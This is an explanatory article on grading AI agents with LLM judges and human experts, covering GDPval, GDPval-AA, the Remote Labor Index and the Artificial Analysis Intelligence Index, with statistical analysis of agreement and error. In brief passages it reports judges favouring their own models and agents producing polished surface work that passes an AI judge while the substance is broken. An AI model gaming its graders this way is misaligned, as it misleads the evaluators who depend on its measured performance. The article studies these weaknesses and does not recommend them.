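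A judge's speed matters most in training, where it has to grade new outputs continually. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training with a comparing judge took roughly six times as long as training with a scoring judge on the same computing resources.

A tournament can reduce the number of comparisons. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by ranking eight attempts at each task. Comparing all pairs takes 28 comparisons. The paper's tournament method takes 14. It compares seven of the attempts with the eighth, then uses the results to seed a knockout. In travel planning, agents trained this way won 32.5% of their test comparisons against a reference agent, nearly matching the 32.9% for agents trained with all pairs. Skipping the knockout reduced the number of comparisons to seven but lowered the win rate to 27.8%.

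### Judges of agent trajectories

Most of the evidence on scoring and comparing comes from short texts. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena contain chatbot replies, and Yu's judges read brief summaries of simulated flights. A judge of agents may have to read a *trajectory*, a transcript with dozens of actions and screenshots. In the two largest tests on trajectories, judges gave only pass/fail verdicts, so the results show how accurate judges are but not whether comparing would have worked better.

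For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs of agents using websites, and experts decided whether each agent had succeeded. None of the 12 judges they tested had a *precision* above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. GPT-4o had the highest precision, 69.8%, and passed 83.1% of the successful runs (its *recall*). The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%.

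These figures show how far each grader distorts the pass rate:

measured pass rate / true pass rate = recall / precision

For GPT-4o the ratio is 0.831/0.698 = 1.19, so it overstated agents' success by 19%. The automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, also overestimated pass rates. For the rule-based checks the ratio is 0.67, so they understated agents' success by a third. Judges were much worse at detecting potential side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for actions that might have unintended side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time, which is too unreliable for guardrails.

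Newer judges have done better on phone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 trajectories from Android apps. The best combination agreed with the human labels 90.9% of the time. It simply showed Gemini 3 Flash the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots. More elaborate methods were not consistently better, and more screenshots didn't always help. At about the same cost, 16 fairly sharp images gave better results than 192 blurry ones.

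The best judge's ranking of the agents also nearly matched the ranking based on human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Across all 30 judges, precision alone did not predict how well a judge would rank agents. A very strict judge can have excellent precision while rejecting much of the good work, and it may reject more from some agents than from others. Wang and colleagues found that one of the two models they examined closely was too strict and the other too lenient, so changing the judge could change an agent's pass rate even if the agent's work stayed the same.

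*ArenaRL* comes closest to testing scoring against comparison on real agent work. Zhang and colleagues found that as agents improved, a scoring judge gave nearly all their attempts between 0.8 and 0.9, and that repeated scores for one attempt varied about as much as scores for different attempts. In the main travel-planning test, agents trained with comparisons won 41.8% of the time against the reference agent, while agents trained with scores won about 17%. But the scoring judge saw only the final answers, while the comparing judge also saw how the agents had reached them. The final test was also a comparison by language models, which could favor agents trained to win such comparisons. Training with comparisons may well have helped, but these two problems make it impossible to tell how much.

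Comparing trajectories may also introduce new errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer trajectories and failures to notice calls to tools that don't exist or wrong values passed to real tools. It damages a correct trajectory in a known way and checks whether the judge still prefers the original. Evaluators could do this with their own agents' runs without paying experts to label them.

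### When to score and when to compare

Separate verdicts are better when the evaluator needs a pass rate or when the criteria are specific enough to check, as with formatting rules. They are also safer when the agents have very different styles, especially if their developers know how the judge works. The evaluator should look at the distribution of scores first, because if half the outputs get a 9, the scores will be little help in identifying the best one.

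Comparison is more useful when most outputs are acceptable and the evaluator wants to know which of a few is better, such as when choosing between two versions of an agent that writes research reports. The evaluator should show the outputs in both orders, use a judge from a third model family, and check whether the winner still wins after a rewrite that changes only its tone. If the verdict changes under these checks, it is more honest to report a tie.

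A judge can also score two outputs side by side. Xie and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, do this for research reports. The judge sees a new report and a reference report together and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted totals then give

score = new report / (new report + reference report)

A result above 0.5 means the new report did better than the reference. The scores also show which criteria made the difference and by how much, which a bare preference does not. But the judge still sees both reports at once, so an assertive style may influence these scores as much as it does a direct comparison. Xie and colleagues argue that seeing both reports lets the judge make finer distinctions. This is plausible, but an evaluator should confirm it on a sample of reports that people have already ranked.

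## GDPval: professional work compared with an expert's

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval compares a model's work with that of an experienced professional. The name refers to gross domestic product, because the tasks come from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. They cover 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and film editors, and take a professional about seven hours on average.

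In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide for colleagues on booking accommodation for members. The guide must include screenshots, look professional and work in print and on a screen. Two excellent guides could look different. A grader could use a rubric to check that every step is there, but it would be harder to check whether a new colleague would find the guide clear.

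Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose comparison because this kind of work is hard to grade automatically and because experts care about style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. They also wanted a measure with no upper limit. Once agents regularly beat the human work, an evaluator can replace it with a stronger model's work, but the results then no longer show how agents compare with people.

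### How the experts compare

OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and the results come from those. The procedure has three steps:

1. A professional with at least four years' experience writes a task based on their own work and supplies a finished deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.
2. The model receives the same request and reference files and produces its own deliverable. It makes three attempts at each task.
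3. Three other experts from the occupation judge each attempt. They see the request, the reference files and the unlabeled deliverables, rank the deliverables, and explain their choice in writing.

Each model therefore gets nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* spent a median of 1.9 minutes on each comparison. GDPval's experts had bigger files to open, but they are also much less likely to have skimmed them.

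The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the contents unchanged, because style is part of the work. An expert who recognized a model's style could have graded its work higher or lower as a result, and it's impossible to tell which from the results.

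### What 71% agreement means

A grade is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts who give the same deliverable the grades H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between two experts is scored 0 if they pick opposite winners and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Agreement averaged 70.8%. A grader who called every pair a tie would score at least 50% against anyone, so 70.8% is weaker agreement than it sounds.

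If there are no ties and each expert has the same chance q of giving the verdict that most experts would give, two independent experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 0.708 then implies that q is about 82%, so a single verdict goes against the majority view a little more than one time in six. The majority of three independent verdicts would match that view about 92% of the time.

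Averaging many verdicts removes most of the noise, but the errors still narrow the gaps between models, as they do on SWE-bench. If most experts would prefer a model's work on 20% of tasks, its measured win rate will be

0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 0.18 = 0.31

By the same arithmetic, a model whose true score is 80% will get about 69%. The models' ranking doesn't change, and each model stays on the same side of parity, but they all appear closer to the experts' level than they are.

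The average also has sampling error. For a model with a 40% win rate, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and 3.3 points if the nine comparisons on each task always came out the same way. The true standard error must be between the two.

Experts agreed more often about weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that experts can more easily tell such a model's work from a human's and seldom prefer it. But some of that agreement is due to chance. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%, and two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. For a model that wins half its comparisons, chance agreement would be 50%. The 71% is an average over weaker and stronger models, so it probably overstates how well experts agree about the strongest ones.

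A chance-corrected statistic would have helped here. Weighted kappa, a standard variant of Cohen's kappa, gives partial credit for near agreement and would suit these grades well, even though Patwardhan and colleagues argue that Cohen's kappa itself is less directly applicable to grades with a middle value.

### Wins, or wins plus ties

Epoch AI, which republishes GDPval's results, charts the share of comparisons that a model won and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting won 31.9% of comparisons and won or tied 34.6%, according to *GDPval*, a page in Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of evaluations hosted by the UK government.

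The gap is small for this model but could be larger for others. Suppose experts call 20% of a model's comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between the model and the professionals. The two are level, but the model scores 40% if only wins count, 60% if ties count as wins, and 50% if each tie counts as half a win.

This matters most for claims that models have caught up with experts. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The 2025 version of the paper describes this as just over half of the tasks, but the later conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues corrects it to just under half. The *GDPval* team's 2026 poster at the same conference includes newer models, the best of which won or tied roughly 74%. Even if a quarter of its comparisons were ties, that model would still have won more often than it lost (49% against 26%).

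### The automated grader

Because expert comparisons are expensive, OpenAI also offers a free automated grader based on GPT-5. It compares the same two deliverables using a rubric that experts wrote for the task. It can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that require internet access or programming languages other than Python.

The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the agreement between experts. The difference looks larger under the same simple model as before. If an expert gives the majority verdict 82% of the time, 65.7% agreement means the automated grader gives it about 74% of the time. The grader therefore makes about 26 errors per 100 verdicts, compared with 18 for an expert.

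The automated grader's errors are also less likely to cancel out. It agreed least with experts about OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favor their own answers. In a possible example from Inspect Evals, a run of GPT-5 (low) got 47.3% from the automated grader, with a margin of error of 6.2 points, while the same model's official score is 34.6% even with ties included. The run used a different scaffold, which might have improved the work, so self-preference is only one possible explanation. Either way, scores from the automated grader aren't comparable with scores from experts.

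### When losing work is still usable

To find out how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts in the same occupation rate them:

- About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, roughly 3%, included work that was harmful or dangerously wrong.
- About 23% said that GPT-5's work was actually better than the human's.
- The rest, about 48%, were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the work although the human's was stronger.

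The 23% is consistent with the agreement figures. With 29% disagreement and a 39% win rate, one would expect a second expert to reverse about 24% of GPT-5's losses.

So roughly seven in ten of the losing deliverables were usable, or better than the human's, in the second expert's opinion. A win rate can therefore be a poor substitute for a pass rate, as the paper's own estimate of time savings shows. In that estimate, GPT-5 attempts a task in about 4.5 minutes, an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and if it isn't good enough, the expert does the whole task in 404 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues use the 39% win rate as the chance that the work is good enough:

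404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

The expert saves hardly any time. But if the expert redid only the work that was bad or catastrophic, which is 29% of the 61% that didn't win, or about 18% of all tasks, the result would be

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.18 × 404) = 2.2

The work would then take less than half as long. This second estimate assumes that all the winning work was usable and that the reviewer catches every serious mistake. Both assumptions are generous. An expert's deliverable may be poor, so work that beats it isn't necessarily good.

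Each task has only one professional's deliverable, so an agent may win because that person's work was unusually poor or lose because it was exceptional. This should roughly even out over 220 tasks, but results for a single occupation rest on five. Having experts also compare two professionals' deliverables for the same task would show how much work varies between professionals.

Presentation accounts for some of the wins and losses. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained black squares. These disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, and its win rate rose by five points. That is a real improvement for a client who has to read the file, but it is little evidence that the model had become better at law or accounting.

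### GDPval-AA: models compared with models

Artificial Analysis uses the same 220 tasks in GDPval-AA, which compares agents with each other. Language models judge pairs of deliverables from two different agents, and the results become Elo ratings. This is much cheaper than hiring experts and makes it practical to rank dozens of models. The company has changed the method twice in 2026.

Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge at first, as DeepLearning.AI reports in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In version 2, released in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a rotating panel of judges, set human performance at 1000, and raised the limit on an agent's turns from 100 to 250. Version 2.1 kept the panel but replaced the human reference point with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1600.

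Artificial Analysis draws one judge from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to decide each match alone, and hides which agent produced which files. Gemini always judges matches with audio or video. Early matches spread each model across many opponents, and later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because the least predictable results are the most informative.

The version 2 ratings set human performance at 1000 and imply surprisingly large leads over it. GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1531, so by the Elo formula it should beat the human work about 95% of the time. LLM Reference's *GDPval* page lists OpenAI's own launch figure for the same model as 84.9%, which would correspond to a lead of only about 300 points. OpenAI may have used a different scaffold, and the page doesn't list who graded the work, but the gap is a reason to doubt that language model judges rate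 human deliverables as highly as experts do. Ratings this far apart may also depend more on chains of matches between models than on direct matches with human work.

### Why ratings from different versions don't compare

The table shows the highest rating at five points in the benchmark's history. The April and June 3 figures come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*.

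| Date | Version | Leading model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 | GPT-5.2 | 1428 |
| April 29, 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.5 | 1777 |
| June 3, 2026 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 |
| June 16, 2026 | 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 1818 |
| Late November 2026 | 2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 |

The best agents' ratings in the last column are slightly lower in November than in early June, but this doesn't show that the agents were worse, because ratings can shift between versions. Opus 4.8 went from 1890 to 1638 in two weeks, although the model hadn't changed. Ratings are much steadier within a version. GPT-5.5 moved only from 1777 to 1769 between April and June.

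Adding a constant to version 2 ratings may not make them comparable with version 1, because Artificial Analysis changed the judges and the turn limit as well as the anchor. Changing only the anchor would have moved every rating by the same amount. Between the two versions, Opus 4.8 fell by 252 points and GPT-5.5 by 238, narrowing the gap between them from 121 to 107, so a single correction nearly works for these two models. It could be badly wrong for a third, since the new judges may grade differently and the higher turn limit helps agents that make good use of a long run.

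Version 2.1 also changed the formula. It uses a model called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes pick the wrong winner. In its standard form, if P is the chance that A deserves to win and η is the chance that the judge reports the deserved result, then

chance that the judge picks A = ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P)

Suppose A wins 75% of its matches against B. The ordinary formula puts A 191 points ahead. If η is 0.9, the same matches imply that A should have won 81% of them, a lead of 255 points. The ratings spread out even though no verdict has changed, so adding a constant can't convert the old ratings into the new ones. Artificial Analysis reports that the order of the models stayed largely the same.

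### The ratings in late 2026

The leading models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page in late November, each at its best setting, were:

| Model | Version 2.1 rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 |

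The top five models are effectively tied. Even the 36-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is within the margin of error for the difference between two scores, which is about 37 points if their errors are independent. Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full are nine points apart, so the higher-scoring model would be expected to win about 51% of matches between them.

A small bias in the judging could also account for that lead. One of the three judges is a Claude model, while Meta has no judge on the panel. If the Claude judge raised Opus 5.5's chance of winning by six percentage points in a third of its matches, the model's overall win rate against an equal opponent would be 52%, which is worth 14 points. There is no evidence of a bias of exactly this size. Drawing judges from three companies limits the advantage any one of them can give its own models, but it doesn't help companies without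 a judge.

Without a human baseline, the current ratings also show only how the models rank, not how good their work is. Artificial Analysis could partly fix this by publishing a rating for the professionals' deliverables alongside the models' ratings, and could check that rating by having experts judge a sample of the same matches.

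## Remote Labor Index: one set of deliverables, a pass rate and a ranking

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a benchmark that tests AI agents on freelance projects. People judge whether a client would accept each agent's work, which gives a pass rate. They also compare different agents' work on the same projects, which gives Elo ratings that rank the agents.

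Most of the 240 projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are real jobs that professionals had already done, largely through the freelance marketplace Upwork. One project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. Each project includes the client's brief, any input files and the professional's finished work.

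The choice of projects affects how low the scores are. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with a client, and excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs. They also needed work that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that this tilts the benchmark toward multimedia. The pass rate therefore doesn't estimate how much of all freelance work AI can do.

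### How people grade a project

An evaluator looks at the brief, the input files and both deliverables, then chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work satisfies the brief less well than the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and the agent's work is better overall.

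Three people grade each deliverable and the majority decides. Verdicts 2 and 3 count as a pass. This turns a comparison with a professional's work into a pass/fail gate in which ties pass, much like the share of wins plus ties on GDPval.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

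The three verdicts leave no obvious place for work that is somewhat worse than the professional's but still usable. Experts described about half of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval this way. The evaluators' training helps a little, because it tells them to forgive minor flaws in the agent's work if the professional's has similar ones. Two careful evaluators could still disagree about a logo that is fine but plainer than the professional's.

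### Six passes out of 240

These were the results at launch in October 2025, with the professionals' Elo rating set at 1000:

| Agent | Projects passed | Pass rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 |

The usual formula for a confidence interval works badly with so few passes. An exact 95% binomial interval includes every true pass rate for which the chance of six or fewer passes and the chance of six or more are both at least 2.5%. For 6 passes out of 240, it runs from 0.9% to 5.4%.

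Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard states that the pass rate has no confidence interval, and an earlier version of the page listed Manus's result as "2.50±0.00". Treating the pass rate as exact is right only for someone interested in just those 240 projects and that one attempt at each.

Because all the agents attempted the same projects, it is fairer to compare two of them only on the projects that exactly one of them passed. If the agents are equally good, each such project is like a coin toss. Five tosses all go the same way 6.25% of the time, and six do so 3.1%. Two agents' totals must therefore differ by at least six before the difference can be significant at the usual 5% level. Manus had the highest total, six, and every other agent passed at least two projects, so no two totals differed by more than four and none of the differences in pass rate were significant.

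This is a *floor effect*, which occurs when a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to zero and the scores barely distinguish better performers from worse ones. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Under the pass/fail gate, these failures score zero, and so does a design that needs one more hour of work.

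Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each passed five projects, worth $858 and $1,280 in total respectively. One well-paid job could account for the difference, so the dollar totals don't help to rank the two agents.

### What the Elo ratings added

For the ratings, evaluators saw two agents' deliverables, with the professional's as a reference, and judged which was closer to something a client would accept and which was of higher quality. The first judgment decided the comparison unless both agents had completed the project, in which case the second did. At launch, no two agents could both have completed more than five of the same projects, so evaluators decided nearly every comparison by judging which failed deliverable was closer to acceptable.

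The ranking uses some information from projects that no agent passed. Manus is 98 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it should win about 64% of their comparisons. Its 41-point lead over Grok 4 implies a win rate of only 56%.

The ratings are not very precise either. Each pair of agents was compared on a median of 25 projects, and GPT-5 was entered with two different scaffolds, so each entry had six opponents and roughly 150 comparisons. That implies a standard error of about 28 points for a rating and 40 for the difference between two ratings. By this rough estimate, the ratings are precise enough to distinguish first place from last but not first from second.

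Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the ratings show steady progress, with newer models generally ahead of older ones. The launch table only weakly supports this. Manus ranks first, although it produced most of its work in June 2025, and Sonnet 4.5, released in September, ranks fourth.

The ratings are also a poor guide to an agent's absolute level of performance, even though they are anchored to professionals at 1000. By the Elo formula, Manus's rating of 509 gives it a 5.6% chance against a professional, but it passed only 2.5% of the projects. For Gemini, the formula gives 3.3%, and the pass rate was 0.8%. Mazeika and colleagues call the two measures fully compatible and don't discuss the discrepancy. A handful of passes is also a weak basis for placing the anchor, since the two ends of Manus's interval, 0.9% and 5.4%, correspond to gaps of about 820 and 500 points between Manus and professionals.

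### Why 94.4% agreement was easy to reach

Evaluators using the final version of the instructions agreed on 94.4% of the pass/fail verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues had revised the instructions and audited the evaluators' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%.

That sounds excellent, but evaluators who reject nearly everything will agree on most deliverables by chance, and the paper doesn't give a chance-corrected figure. If each evaluator passed about 4% of deliverables, which fits the published numbers, chance agreement would be 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3%, and

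κ = (0.944 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.27

When comparing agents, evaluators chose the same one of three answers only 56.9% of the time. With chance agreement at 33%, kappa is about 0.36. After correcting for chance, the pass/fail verdicts may therefore be no more reliable than the comparisons, although they look far more reliable. Most disagreements in the comparisons were mild, with one evaluator picking a winner and the other calling a tie. Evaluators picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

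The disagreements over passing matter, even though they are infrequent, because only 1.7% of deliverables passed. If each pair of the three evaluators disagrees on 5.6% of deliverables, 8.4% of deliverables get a split vote. So for every pass there were nearly four deliverables that one evaluator accepted and the other two rejected, unless the later audit overturned some of the passes.

In that audit, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass. They also checked 50 random projects for wrong rejections and found none, which puts the rate of wrong rejections below 5.8% with 95% confidence. Manus passed only 6 projects, so even a rate that low could change its result considerably. If 5.8% of its 234 rejections were wrong, its true total would be about 20. The real rate is probably much lower, but 50 projects are too few to rule out a rate near 5.8%.

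Because failures were easy to spot, grading was also quick. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to reach a pass/fail verdict and could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improved and their flaws became harder to spot, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. The 2026 results include no agreement figure. Brand and Burnham add that nobody has stated how many people grade each deliverable in the later rounds, or what stops evaluators from judging on superficial features. Epoch AI's verdict on the benchmark, given on its *Remote Labor Index* page, is "Not enough info".

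### The results in July 2026

The latest results are in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026:

| Agent | Projects passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous best) | 10 | 4.2% |

Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%. Evaluators had graded only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 now has successors, so today's best agents would probably score higher.

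At pass rates this high, the pass/fail gate can start to rank agents. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 would be significant even if the two had no passes in common, but Opus 4.8's lead of five over GPT-5.5 is still too small to be significant, however much their passes overlap.

The rise from 2.5% came partly from better models and partly from changes to the test setup. At launch, some agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software, and Brand and Burnham think this probably understated what the models could do. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a graphics chip where needed and more than 30 professional applications. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent criticized each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget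 ran out. Nobody has published a launch model's score in the new setup, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from better models.

The July results don't include Elo ratings, which would have been useful because the pass rate still misses a lot of improvement. In one project, agents had to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but it didn't raise Fable 5's pass rate because the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional and a client would have rejected it.

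### The automated judge

Paying people to grade every new model is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built a judge. It is an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned it on four older models, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had passed 3.3% of their work, and the Center set a single threshold so that the judge would pass about the same share. It then ran the judge on two models that had played no part in the tuning:

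| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The tuning was weaker than it looks because it matched only the overall pass rate of 3.3%, and a judge can match that rate while passing the wrong deliverables.

On the new models, the judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 15, and 45 of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 20. Even if the judge passed every project that people passed, it wrongly accepted at least 28 of GPT-5.5's 225 failures (12%) and 25 of Opus 4.8's 220 (11%). It passed so few of the older models' projects that it can't have wrongly accepted more than about 3.4% of their failures. Its false acceptance rate therefore more than tripled when the models changed, so it can't be measured once and subtracted as a fixed error.

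### Why the threshold drifted

The Center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills that agents lack when doing it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at the geometry. The explanation is plausible, although the Center doesn't report how the judge graded that project or how many of the judge's errors were of this kind.

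A threshold can drift a long way without the judge suddenly failing. Suppose the judge scores each deliverable and the scores follow a bell curve. A threshold that passes 3.3% of the older models' work is about 1.8 standard deviations above their average. If new models score 0.9 standard deviations higher on average, the same threshold passes about 18%. People's verdicts, treated the same way, imply an improvement of only 0.3 to 0.45 standard deviations. The judge's scores therefore imply two to three times as much improvement as people's verdicts do, presumably because the visible parts of the work improved faster than the rest.

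The critic may have made this worse. The new models revised their work until an AI reviewer approved it, and the judge is another AI reviewer with much the same job. If the older models worked without a critic, which seems likely, then the Center tuned the judge on work that no critic had reviewed and applied it to work already revised to pass a similar review. Running the judge on drafts from before the critic's first review would test whether the critic had this effect.

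### How much the 0.90 correlation shows

The judge's ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by people. The Center concludes that the judge can't replace people for measuring absolute capability, which is clearly right. It also concludes that the judge is useful for tracking relative progress, but that conclusion rests on very little data.

The Center names only six models that the judge graded. A judge that ranked the two new models above the four older ones, but ordered the models within each group at random, would average a correlation of about 0.69. Any correlation above that depends on the order within each group, which the human verdicts don't establish. The four older models passed between 6 and 10 projects each and the two new ones passed 15 and 20, so no two models in the same group differ by the six projects needed to tell them apart.

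The judge's errors also happened to favor the better models, exaggerating the real lead that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had over the older ones. The same errors would have raised the ranking of a model that had learned to make nicer pictures without doing better work. The judge was about equally lenient with the two new models, and a five-project difference between them shrank to two.

Dividing the next model's score by two or three won't correct it, because the right divisor depends on the model. A safer way to reduce human grading is to use the judge's results to choose which projects people grade. For Opus 4.8, people could have graded the 45 projects that the judge passed and a random 50 of the 195 that it rejected, for a total of 95 projects instead of 240. Grading the first group would reveal every false acceptance, and grading the second would give a rough estimate of how much acceptable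 work the judge had rejected.

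## Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: mixed graders in one report

The Remote Labor Index reported its pass rate and Elo ratings separately. Someone choosing between a dozen models often wants a single number, which the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index provides by averaging nine evaluations with very different graders. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on October 27. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

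Artificial Analysis gives the nine evaluations these graders and weights:

| Evaluation | Work | Grader | Form of the grade | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research at a command line | Tests | Pass/fail | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work at a command line | Tests | Pass/fail | 10% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | Grading server | Pass/fail | 10% |
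| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows | Checks on the final state | Share of objectives, with a guardrail gate | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | Tests and a judge | Weighted score, with a gate | 15% |
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | Judges | Elo rating | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | Judge with an answer key | Accuracy (10%) and non-hallucination rate (5%) | 15% |
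| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | Judge with an answer key | Pass/fail | 10% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | Judge with a rubric | All-pass | 5% |

Programs alone determine 40% of the total and judges alone 45%, while FrontierCode uses both. No part of the total comes from people reading a model's work. In the last three evaluations the model only answers questions, so the index doesn't measure only agents.

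### Blockers and partial credit in FrontierCode 2.0

Some of the mixing happens inside a single task. FrontierCode 2.0 keeps the first version's rule that a patch scores 0 if it fails any blocker (a requirement for merging). Any other patch scores

weight of the criteria met / total weight

An invented task has four criteria: the patch fixes the bug (weight 4), breaks nothing else (3), includes useful tests (2) and follows the naming conventions (1). The first two are blockers. A patch that lacks only the tests scores 80%. A patch that fixes the bug and fails only by breaking something else scores 0, instead of the 70% it would get from the weights alone.

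The benchmark's overall score is therefore the share of attempts that clear every blocker, multiplied by the average score of those attempts. Opus 5.5's score of 46% could mean that it cleared the blockers half the time with nearly perfect code (50% × 92%) or more often with worse code (60% × 77%). A developer would want to know which, but the index includes only the overall score. Lu and colleagues also reported the pass rate when they introduced the benchmark.

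The blockers have also become more demanding. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), tasks in the new version have 43% more blockers, and many of the criteria test thoroughness. For example, an issue may describe a bug in one part of the code that also exists in a neighboring part, and the agent should find and fix both. Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on the new version, and Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 28. The tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files, so the stricter gate only partly explains these changes.

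Each extra blocker adds a chance of failing good work by mistake, as does each extra criterion in GDP.pdf's all-pass rule. If each blocker independently fails a flawless patch 2% of the time, that patch gets zero 13% of the time with seven blockers and 18% of the time with ten.

For complex tasks in FrontierCode, a language model adapts the tests to the function names and error messages in the agent's patch. This would pass many of the correct solutions that SWE-bench's narrow tests reject, but a model that edits tests could also hide a real fault. Each task's author therefore tried to get a deliberately bad solution to pass and a valid but unusual one to fail, and revised the criteria if either attempt succeeded.

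### The hallucination gate in Harvey LAB-AA

Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs outside the index, has 120 tasks in which agents produce legal documents. It puts a gate on top of an all-pass rule. Three judges each apply the whole rubric, and the score for a task is

0 if the document contains a material hallucination

number of judges who passed every criterion / 3 otherwise

A memo that completely satisfies two of the three judges scores 67%, but the same memo with an invented court case scores zero. This seems right for legal work, because a lawyer who files a document with an invented case is in trouble however good the rest of it is.

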